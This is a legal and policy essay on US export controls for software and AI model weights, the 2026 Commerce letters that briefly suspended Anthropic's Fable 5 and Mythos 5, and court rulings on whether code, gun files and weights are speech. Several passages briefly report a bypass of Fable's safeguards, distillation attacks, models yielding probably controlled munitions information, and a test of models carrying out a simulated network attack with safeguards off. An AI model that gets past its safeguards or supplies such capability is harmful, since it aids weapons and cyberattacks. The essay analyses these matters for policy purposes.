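Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Two sets of rules matter most for files. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and the technical data for making them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR under a 2018 statute.

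The Commerce Department gives each type of controlled item a number on its control list. Encryption software, for example, is 5D002. The 5 is the category for telecommunications and information security, and the D means software. An E in place of the D means "technology", which is information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's number, the destination, the recipient and what the recipient plans to do with it. Anyone who willfully exports without a required licence can get up to twenty years in prison.

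Under the deemed-export rule, a Boston firm that shows controlled technology to a French engineer on its staff has exported it to France, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule covers technology and source code but not object code. The firm could therefore give the same engineer a compiled program without making a deemed export.

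These rules do not forbid an American to keep a file at home. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* states that there are "no EAR obligations" unless someone exports, re-exports or transfers the item. Re-exporting means sending the item from one foreign country to another, and transferring it means changing its user or use within a foreign country. A citizen who keeps a controlled file on a drive in Ohio and never shares it with a foreign person does none of these things.

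The regulations come closest to punishing possession in General Prohibition Ten, which forbids people to store or use a controlled item, but only if they know that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. The rule could cover an American data centre that holds a customer's weights knowing that the customer plans to send them to an unlicensed buyer abroad.

### Published files

The EAR also exclude most information that is already public. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available through a public library, an open conference or an ordinary website qualifies. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the exclusion exists because controlling widely available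 information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate.

Because of the exclusion, a company that needs a licence to send a file to one customer in Dubai might not need one to post the same file where everyone in Dubai can download it.

Most open-weight models seem to qualify as published, although WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that this can depend on a model's licence. A developer who lets people download the weights but forbids them to share copies has arguably restricted "further dissemination". BIS's encryption guidance treats a product that incorporates public source code as a new item, which isn't public just because the code is. By the same reasoning, if a company fine-tunes a public model and doesn't release the result, the new weights are unpublished and might fall outside the exclusion.

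Section 734.7 has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for gun designs posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. The Commerce Department could add a third for model weights by amending the regulation, without a new law from Congress.

### How encryption became almost free to export

In the early 1990s, the State Department kept strong encryption software on the munitions list, along with tanks and missiles. Companies could generally get quick approval to export a mass-market product only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of workstations to find one in three and a half hours.

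President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list at the end of 1996. The new rules allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. The rules' exclusion for published software did not cover encryption software, so posting the code on the internet could count as exporting it, although mailing a printed book of the same code abroad did not.

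The Commerce Department dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000, it let companies export most commercial encryption of any key length after a single technical review, and it let people post free source code online if they notified the government. The January 2000 changes followed free-speech lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger and years of industry complaints.

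Export controls on encryption software never fully ended. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for research universities, still lists encryption software as an exception to the rule that public software is exempt from the EAR. But people who publish encryption source code now have to, at most, email the government.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department during these changes, treats encryption as a lesson for AI in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He lists it among several cases in which strict American controls encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he doesn't conclude that weak controls are better, because goods sold freely around the world also end up in China and Russia.

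### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department first put model weights on its export control list in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was mostly about computer chips, but it also created an entry for weights, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Classifying weights as technology matters because a lawyer might otherwise compare them to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes.

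The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. When Commerce issued the rule, it didn't think any existing model met the definition.

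This definition identifies a file by its origin, and the rule specified that a foreign-made model would remain controlled even if someone rounded or fine-tuned its weights. But nobody can count training operations by looking at the weights, so an investigator would need the developer's records or an estimate.

Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Commerce planned to refuse most applications but normally approve exports to eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule exempted many transfers to companies based in those places. It also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls.

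Open weights were exempt, and publishing them could also exempt other models. 4E091 did not cover any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a Chinese company had released a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could then have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence under this entry. The threshold would therefore rise automatically as open models advanced (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company could also have trained a published model further in private and exported the result, provided the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

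According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption, BIS exempted open weights because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind later. In the fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House promised that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

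The rules treated closed weights much more strictly. Foreign data centres that wanted special approval to receive American chips had to follow security guidelines. If a thief could extract a controlled model's weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to limit that connection to a narrow, carefully checked interface. A connection of about 9 kilobytes a second would be fast enough to copy a 140-gigabyte file in that time. However, the guidelines did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights".

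The control on weights never had much practical effect. Companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### The June 2026 letters

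Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the afternoon of Friday, 12 June, after a report of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter expressly included deemed exports.

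Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had acted only after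 Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's exemption for "certain trusted partners", which also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported bypass, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say it might collect users' nationality.

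Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and expressly created no mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the letter imposed mandatory licensing on one company, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, while leaving comparable models alone. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

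### Is using a model an export?

People who used Fable never received its weights, which stayed on the computers that ran the model. Under the letter, letting a foreign person use Fable this way still counted as exporting the model itself.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. He thinks the weights fit export law best. But a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handled them, not ordinary users.

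Commerce's own past positions make the access theory difficult to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In 2016 BIS also explained that merely having potential access to technology does not "release" it. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. (The inference isn't conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws just to settle a doubt.)

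The two legal provisions that Lutnick cited also fit his order poorly. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied equally to ordinary businesses in Canada. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that people would need the models to develop, produce or use, and the models meet the definition of "technology" only if there is such an item.

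The government could argue that access gives away the model indirectly. In "distillation", a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though programmers can likewise reconstruct source code from it with effort. The comparison is a good one, and distillation is arguably even further from exporting the weights, because it produces a different file that only imitates the original's behaviour.

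A narrower theory is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers simple questions about items on the munitions list. Every model produced information that would probably be subject to control in at least one category, although the testers did not check its accuracy by building anything. In *Just Security*, the institute argues that the company running the model is probably the exporter of such an answer. The exclusion for published information might not protect the company, because a reply to one user is not a publication and a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Judge Warren found that Howard Morland had combined facts in this way in his H-bomb article.

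That theory could justify requiring a licence to send a missile design to Russia, but it doesn't explain a worldwide ban that also stopped Fable from doing harmless tasks, such as correcting a Norwegian user's spelling. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual question the two sides disagreed on.

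The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion, since anyone could use Fable. This seems doubtful, because the regulation covers open subscriptions to the information itself, and Fable's subscribers never received the model.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled on whether access counts as an export.

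### Can export controls work on open weights?

Downloading an open-weight model does not raise the dispute about access, because the user receives the whole file. A developer in California who sends unpublished weights to someone in Berlin is exporting them in the ordinary sense. Once the developer posts the weights for everyone, the exclusion for published material applies, so the current rules do not restrict downloads, the kind of transfer that most resembles an export.

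Commerce could remove weights from the exclusion, as it did for encryption, but it would probably face similar free-speech lawsuits. It would also need a practical way to enforce the change. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

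The government could most obviously intervene before publication, when a single company has the file and can be ordered not to release it. It could also control computer chips, which might work at least for the largest models. Just holding Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes of weights in memory would take 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that to 18 chips, and a model with 70 billion weights would need only two even at 16 bits. Chip controls would therefore do much less to stop someone from running a smaller model.

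R Street is more sceptical. It argues that export controls work only on things that can be physically tracked, such as equipment with serial numbers that inspectors can visit, and that a model in the cloud can't be tracked this way. But Anthropic shut down its models within hours of getting the letter, which shows that a company hosting a model can enforce a ban, although Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. Once a model's weights are published, the company can no longer shut it down.

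Export controls on open models would also do little to prevent domestic crime. An earlier essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access while doing little to stop misuse by Americans. A criminal in Ohio who downloads a model from a company in California exports nothing, so a government would need a domestic law on supply, possession or use to address that case. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail in their aims and relying more on the companies that provide access to models.

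Foreign competition further weakens the case for export controls. An August 2026 essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Those models are already useful to attackers, though less so than the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July test by the British and American governments in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt in ten, and the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed it in six or seven in ten. American controls could therefore still deny foreign attackers some capability, but less over time if Chinese developers keep catching up and publishing their work.

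By the summer, US officials were also considering how to keep Chinese models out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models.

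Export controls mainly restrict what leaves the United States, so they are poorly suited to stopping people there from downloading foreign models. Sanctions can restrict imports as well as exports, but the main sanctions statute bars the president from using it to block "informational materials", such as books and films. If weights count as informational materials, that limit could protect people who download them, and the government would need a new law, such as one of the bills in Congress against importing foreign models.

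Under China's export controls, companies need permission to send listed technologies abroad. In 2020, China added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to the list. Chinese developers have nevertheless continued to publish the weights of their language models. Beijing could prevent future releases more easily than Washington could keep them out of the United States, but people abroad would still have the models they had already downloaded.

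## When computer code counts as speech: encryption, DVDs and printed guns

The encryption controls of the 1990s led to the first important rulings on whether the First Amendment protects computer programs. If a program is speech, the government has to justify restricting it under one of the constitutional tests, but if it is only a tool, the government can restrict it about as easily as it can restrict lock picks.

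Judges often start by asking whether the program at issue is in source code or object code. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, which a processor can run. For example, the line of source code "return a + b" adds two numbers, and a compiler for an ordinary PC can turn it into the four bytes 141, 4, 55 and 195.

### Encryption code in the 1990s

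Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. Snuffle turned a hash function, which Americans could legally export, into a strong encryption system, which they could not (NOVA Next, *Is Code Free Speech?*). Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle along with its source code. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*), and Bernstein sued.

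The district court ruled for him. It compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, and it considered object code protected language too, because "the object program still contains the text of the source program". That last claim is hard to accept, because the four bytes above still add two numbers but no longer contain the names "a" and "b", and any comments the programmer had written would also be gone.

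On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the result by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion was narrower than the district court's and covered only source code, because the panel had no evidence about how people might use object code to express ideas. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them.

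The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, so the government's theory would then remove protection from ordinary speech, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). She held that the licence requirement was an invalid prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for building things, and that Bernstein should have argued only about his own academic use of it.

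The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened the export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The most famous ruling behind the slogan "code is speech" therefore binds no court, although judges still cite it. Rozenshtein argues that the slogan overstates the ruling, since the panel held only that a text can be speech even though it is code.

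Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged the same controls using Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed the source code for several encryption programs. The State Department told Karn that he could export the book freely but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code on it. A foreign reader could type in the code from the book, but using the disk would be easier.

Karn lost in the federal district court in Washington in 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the code and its comments, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the government had a strong interest in stopping foreign powers from encrypting their messages and was not trying to suppress any idea in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because encryption had moved to the Commerce Department's control list. The case ended without a final ruling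 on speech, so Richey's opinion is also weak authority.

In the third case, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means" of exchanging ideas about programming, and that precedent still stands. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

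Judge Cheryl Krause reviewed these cases for another appeals court in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). She notes that the Ninth Circuit looked at how cryptographers used source code, while the Sixth Circuit required only that people *could* use it to express ideas. *Junger* is binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the Sixth Circuit told a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the export rules without saying whether the rules would pass, so Junger did not win the right to post his code.

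### What code says and what it does

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, went a step further in the DeCSS case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It applied intermediate scrutiny to a program and decided the case under that standard. Eric Corley had posted both source code and object code, and the court asked who was communicating with whom.

The court held that instructions from a programmer to a computer are never speech, but that messages from a program to its user sometimes are. It had considered such messages a year earlier, in a case about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had encouraged customers to obey the signals mechanically, and the court did not think the signals deserved protection just because they were in words. In the later case, the court also held that code one programmer shows to another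 is speech, and it included object code because a skilled person can learn from it.

Corley still lost. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act applied to DeCSS because it could decrypt DVDs when run on a computer, regardless of what it might teach a programmer. The court therefore considered the burden on speech incidental, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the order against posting the program.

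Suppose a very weak encryption program moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". People can learn the method by reading the source code, just as they could from an English sentence, but they can also run the program to scramble a message without learning the method. A law against explaining the method in any language would target the code's content and face strict scrutiny. If the law instead banned supplying programs that encrypt messages, it would target the code's function, and would restrict the explanation only because the explanation and the tool are in the same file.

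Fletcher had thought that the government could not regulate what code does without also regulating what it expresses. The judges in *Corley* agreed that the two were hard to separate, but they asked which one the law targeted. They also thought code was more dangerous than a recipe or a blueprint, because a person has to understand a recipe and act on it, whereas a program can run after a single click.

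Running a program raises a separate free-speech question from publishing it. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* gives the example of a driverless car. Its programmers may express ideas when they write the software, but the car expresses nothing when it turns a corner. An artist who uses a program to generate pictures has a stronger free-speech claim, because the pictures are themselves expressive.

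### Kerr's padlock

The law professor Orin Kerr attacked the reasoning in *Junger* soon after the decision, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes at length. Kerr argued that if a thing becomes speech because it conveys information about itself, the First Amendment covers all human conduct. The most effective way for an inventor to explain a new padlock is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, so by that reasoning the padlock is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. The same is true of robbing a bank, which is a very good way to teach bank robbery, and of kicking people in the shins, which conveys the idea of doing so.

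The best reply is that source code, unlike a padlock, is a text. People designed programming languages partly so that they could read one another's programs. Programmers choose helpful names and write comments for human readers, and the computer ignores the comments. Bernstein's code also expressed a method that was separate from his particular program. A colleague could read the code, find a weakness and publish a better version in another language. The comparison of code to a musical score in *Junger* supports this reply, because a score is also a text that specialists write for each other.

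Krause agrees with Kerr. She writes that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She goes a little too far when she says that code can do this "by the very fact of its having been written", since a program does nothing until someone runs it, just as a score does nothing until someone plays it. But she is right that the comparison with music can't justify protecting all code, because people often run programs they have never read and don't intend to read.

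The reply works well for source code that people write for each other, such as Bernstein's, but badly for most object code. Programmers rarely read object code and usually share it so that someone can run it, so it is much more like the padlock. Kerr's objection is therefore stronger against the broad rule in *Junger* than against the narrower one in *Bernstein*, which depended on evidence that cryptographers used code to communicate.

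### The Liberator

The next cases concerned gun designs. In 2012 Cody Wilson co-founded Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that aimed to make gun control technologically irrelevant (von Sohsten, 2026, *Is Code Protected Speech?*). In May 2013 it published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make one at home, without a serial number or a background check.

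Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down. It said they were technical data under the arms export rules, and that posting them on the internet exported them to foreigners without approval. Wilson complied, and in 2015 his company sued, arguing that the approval requirement was a prior restraint on speech.

The company asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish the files while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a lower court's refusal. The majority declined to decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that wrongly blocking the files would deprive the company of its rights only temporarily, but that nobody could recall them once they were published. Judge Warren had used a similar argument to block the H-bomb article in 1979. The argument is weaker for files that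 have already spread. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, told NOVA Next in 2018 that people had been copying the company's files for years.

The dissenting judge complained that the government had suppressed lawful, unclassified information by invoking "national security". The judge also noted that officials could refuse approval almost at will, without meaningful court review. Fletcher had found the same defect in the encryption rules.

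In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files from 1 August. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably lose on free-speech grounds. The spokesman's account is evidence of what government lawyers thought, but a settlement sets no precedent.

Washington and other states sued to stop the settlement, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked it. The states argued mainly that the State Department had not followed the procedures for removing items from the munitions list, so the case did not produce a ruling on free speech either. The judge threw out the government's permission in November 2019. The government then moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's list and created the exception for printable gun designs in its rule on published files. The states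 challenged that too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had not allowed courts to review the decision.

### New Jersey and the Third Circuit

New Jersey relied on state law rather than export law. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws if it published gun files for New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute "digital instructions" that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The ban covers sending such instructions to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

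The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, challenged the law. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which of them should hear the case. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled on 12 February 2026. Krause wrote the opinion for a unanimous panel.

She rejected the company's argument that all code is speech. Code with a purely functional purpose and use gets no First Amendment protection, so a state can restrict it without satisfying even intermediate scrutiny. She compared such code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they contain a lot of information. She also thought that protecting all code would cast doubt on laws against distributing viruses and ransomware.

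To decide whether particular code is speech, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. In *Junger*, by contrast, it was enough that the code was source code.

In practice, the ruling was a victory for New Jersey's ban, as newspapers and campaigners have said, because the ban remains in force. But the court did not decide that gun files are unprotected. It dismissed the case because the company gave too little detail about the files in its complaint. The complaint covered everything from printable models to plain-text notes on federal gun law, and the company did not explain which files the statute banned or what people did with them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it had declined.

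A better complaint would have forced the judges to face a difficult question, because gun designs are neither source code nor object code. The common .stl format describes an object's surface as a list of triangles. A cube needs twelve, two for each face, and a gun part needs far more. Each triangle has three corners with three coordinates each, so the cube's file contains 108 coordinates. Nobody writes these numbers by hand or reads them one by one, but they aren't instructions for a processor either. Another program has to convert the shape into printer movements. Krause acknowledged that such files "may not, as a technical matter, fit neatly" into the usual framework.

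The company also argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, since one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Krause disagreed. She wrote that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that if the answer is doubtful, the prosecution fails to prove its case. This ruling helps legislatures that want to define a banned file by its function. But New Jersey's definition covers a narrow group of digital models that can already do a specific job, and the court did not consider a file that somebody would first have to modify.

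The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court in August. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The petition also raises the dispute over which court should have heard the case, so the justices could take the case without addressing the question about code.

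### States that punish possession

In 2026 some states went beyond banning the distribution of gun files and banned possessing them. The clearest example is the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026), which the governor signed in March. It forbids possessing "digital firearm manufacturing code" "with an intent to distribute the code", except to a federally licensed manufacturer or a dealer licensed only for repairs. It also forbids possessing such code "with an intent to manufacture a firearm" using a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine, with the same two exceptions. A first violation carries a $500 penalty and is not a crime. A second is a misdemeanor, and later ones are gross misdemeanors.

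A hobbyist in Seattle can therefore keep the Liberator files out of curiosity. If the hobbyist decides to print the pistol, possessing the same files becomes illegal before the printer is switched on. An earlier draft would have presumed this intention from possession alone and left the holder to disprove it. Walsh (2026) proposed an amendment to *SHB 2320* that would have deleted the presumption, then withdrew the amendment, but the possession clauses that the legislature passed don't include the presumption. The presumption would have brought the law close to banning possession itself, because people can't easily prove that they don't intend to print a gun from a file.

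New York created a similar offence as part of its budget. It applies to people who possess gun-making code and intend either to make a prohibited item illegally or to distribute the code to someone who is not allowed to have it. The offence is a class A misdemeanor, according to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Regulation of Convertible Pistols and Pistol Converters (the “Glock Ban”)*.

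New Jersey's new law may be broader. FastDemocracy records that it took effect as an act on 12 January 2026 and describes it as creating a crime of "possessing digital instructions to illegally manufacture firearms". The New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025), on the companion bill, first describes an offence of possession "with the intent to manufacture or produce a firearm", but then says that an unlicensed person who "knowingly possesses firearm digital instructions" is guilty, without mentioning that intent. The maximum sentence is eighteen months. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* also describes a ban on possession by unlicensed people, without mentioning intent. If the offence requires an intention to make a gun, it resembles Washington's. If knowledge is enough, New Jersey punishes people for keeping a design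 they never plan to use, and a court would have to consider whether the First Amendment allows that.

Colorado considered banning possession of digital files for making guns, but dropped the ban. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components* (2026) shows that the original bill covered people who possessed files "in circumstances that indicate intent" to make guns illegally or distribute the files. Rally for Our Rights, a gun-rights group, reported that legislators had removed the whole section on digital files. In *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 into Law*, published after the governor signed the rest of the bill, the gun-control group Everytown asked for a law on possession in the next session.

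American police recovered and traced about 92,700 suspected home-made guns between 2017 and 2023, a figure that supporters of these laws can cite. The total includes guns built from kits, so it doesn't show how many came from downloaded files. It also can't show whether banning possession of the files would reduce the number, since states with these laws generally ban making the guns already.

### What the cases settle

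The Second, Third and Sixth Circuits all accept that code can be speech, but none of them thinks this exempts it from regulation. In *Corley*, the court upheld a ban on distributing a program because of what the program does. A restriction on code is therefore more likely to be upheld if the government can point to a specific harm the code causes when someone runs it, and less likely if officials can refuse a licence for any reason, which troubled both the panel in *Bernstein* and the dissenting judge in the 2016 gun case. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on these questions.

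It is still unclear whether object code counts as speech. The district court in *Bernstein* protected it, the Ninth Circuit panel left the question open, and *Corley* treated it as speech when one programmer shows it to another. In the Third Circuit, the answer depends on how people use the code. A company that distributes a compiled program to customers who will only run it has a weaker claim to protection there than a researcher who posts the same file for colleagues to analyse.

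There is even less law on data files, such as a list of triangles or a table of measurements. Defense Distributed argued that its files were protected because they were information, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. The Court in that case struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. Krause replied that the Court had objected to Vermont's attempt to suppress a particular message and had not decided that all data are speech. Her reading is defensible, but the Court also said there was "a strong argument" that the records themselves were speech, so another appeals court could reasonably disagree with her.

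None of these courts considered whether the government can punish someone for merely keeping code. Bernstein, Karn, Junger, Corley and Wilson all wanted to publish or export it. The Third Circuit's questions about who is communicating with whom are hard to apply to a person who keeps a file on a drive and shows it to nobody. A prosecutor could argue that such a person isn't speaking. The defendant could cite *Stanley v. Georgia* and answer that the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information and keep it at home. The new state offences could bring that argument before a judge, though a case under Washington's law would also involve the defendant's plan to print a gun or share the file.

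## Are model weights speech?

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics warned the Commerce Department, relying on the encryption cases of the 1990s, that controls on exporting model weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein replied the following week that weights have little in common with the source code in those cases. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether weights are speech, and the answer would determine which constitutional test a restriction on them has to pass.

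The slogan "AI is speech" can mean that developers have a right to publish weights, that users have a right to run a model, or that the First Amendment protects what the model produces. A law can restrict one of these without restricting the others. A state law forbidding chatbots to criticise the governor would restrict outputs, but everyone could still download weights. Under a ban on posting large weights files online, people could still use the chatbots that companies host. A ban on running a language model on a home computer would burden people who have never published anything. A possession ban would burden many of the same people, because keeping a file isn't publishing it.

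### The case against protection

Rozenshtein puts a few lines of Python that create a toy neural network next to the network's weights, which are a list of numbers. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean. Courts have protected source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas people mostly share weights so that a machine can run them.

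In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that no person writes model weights, because a training program sets them. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic misuse, but which the governor vetoed in September 2024. When a case concerns conduct rather than words, such as burning a flag, the Supreme Court has asked whether the person meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers would probably understand it. Salib and colleagues think weights would usually fail both parts of that test.

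They accept that the First Amendment limits some regulation of AI, and they think courts would rightly strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government. But they see general-purpose models as tools for expression, and courts protect tools less than they protect speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies sharing weights as conduct, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

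### The case for protection

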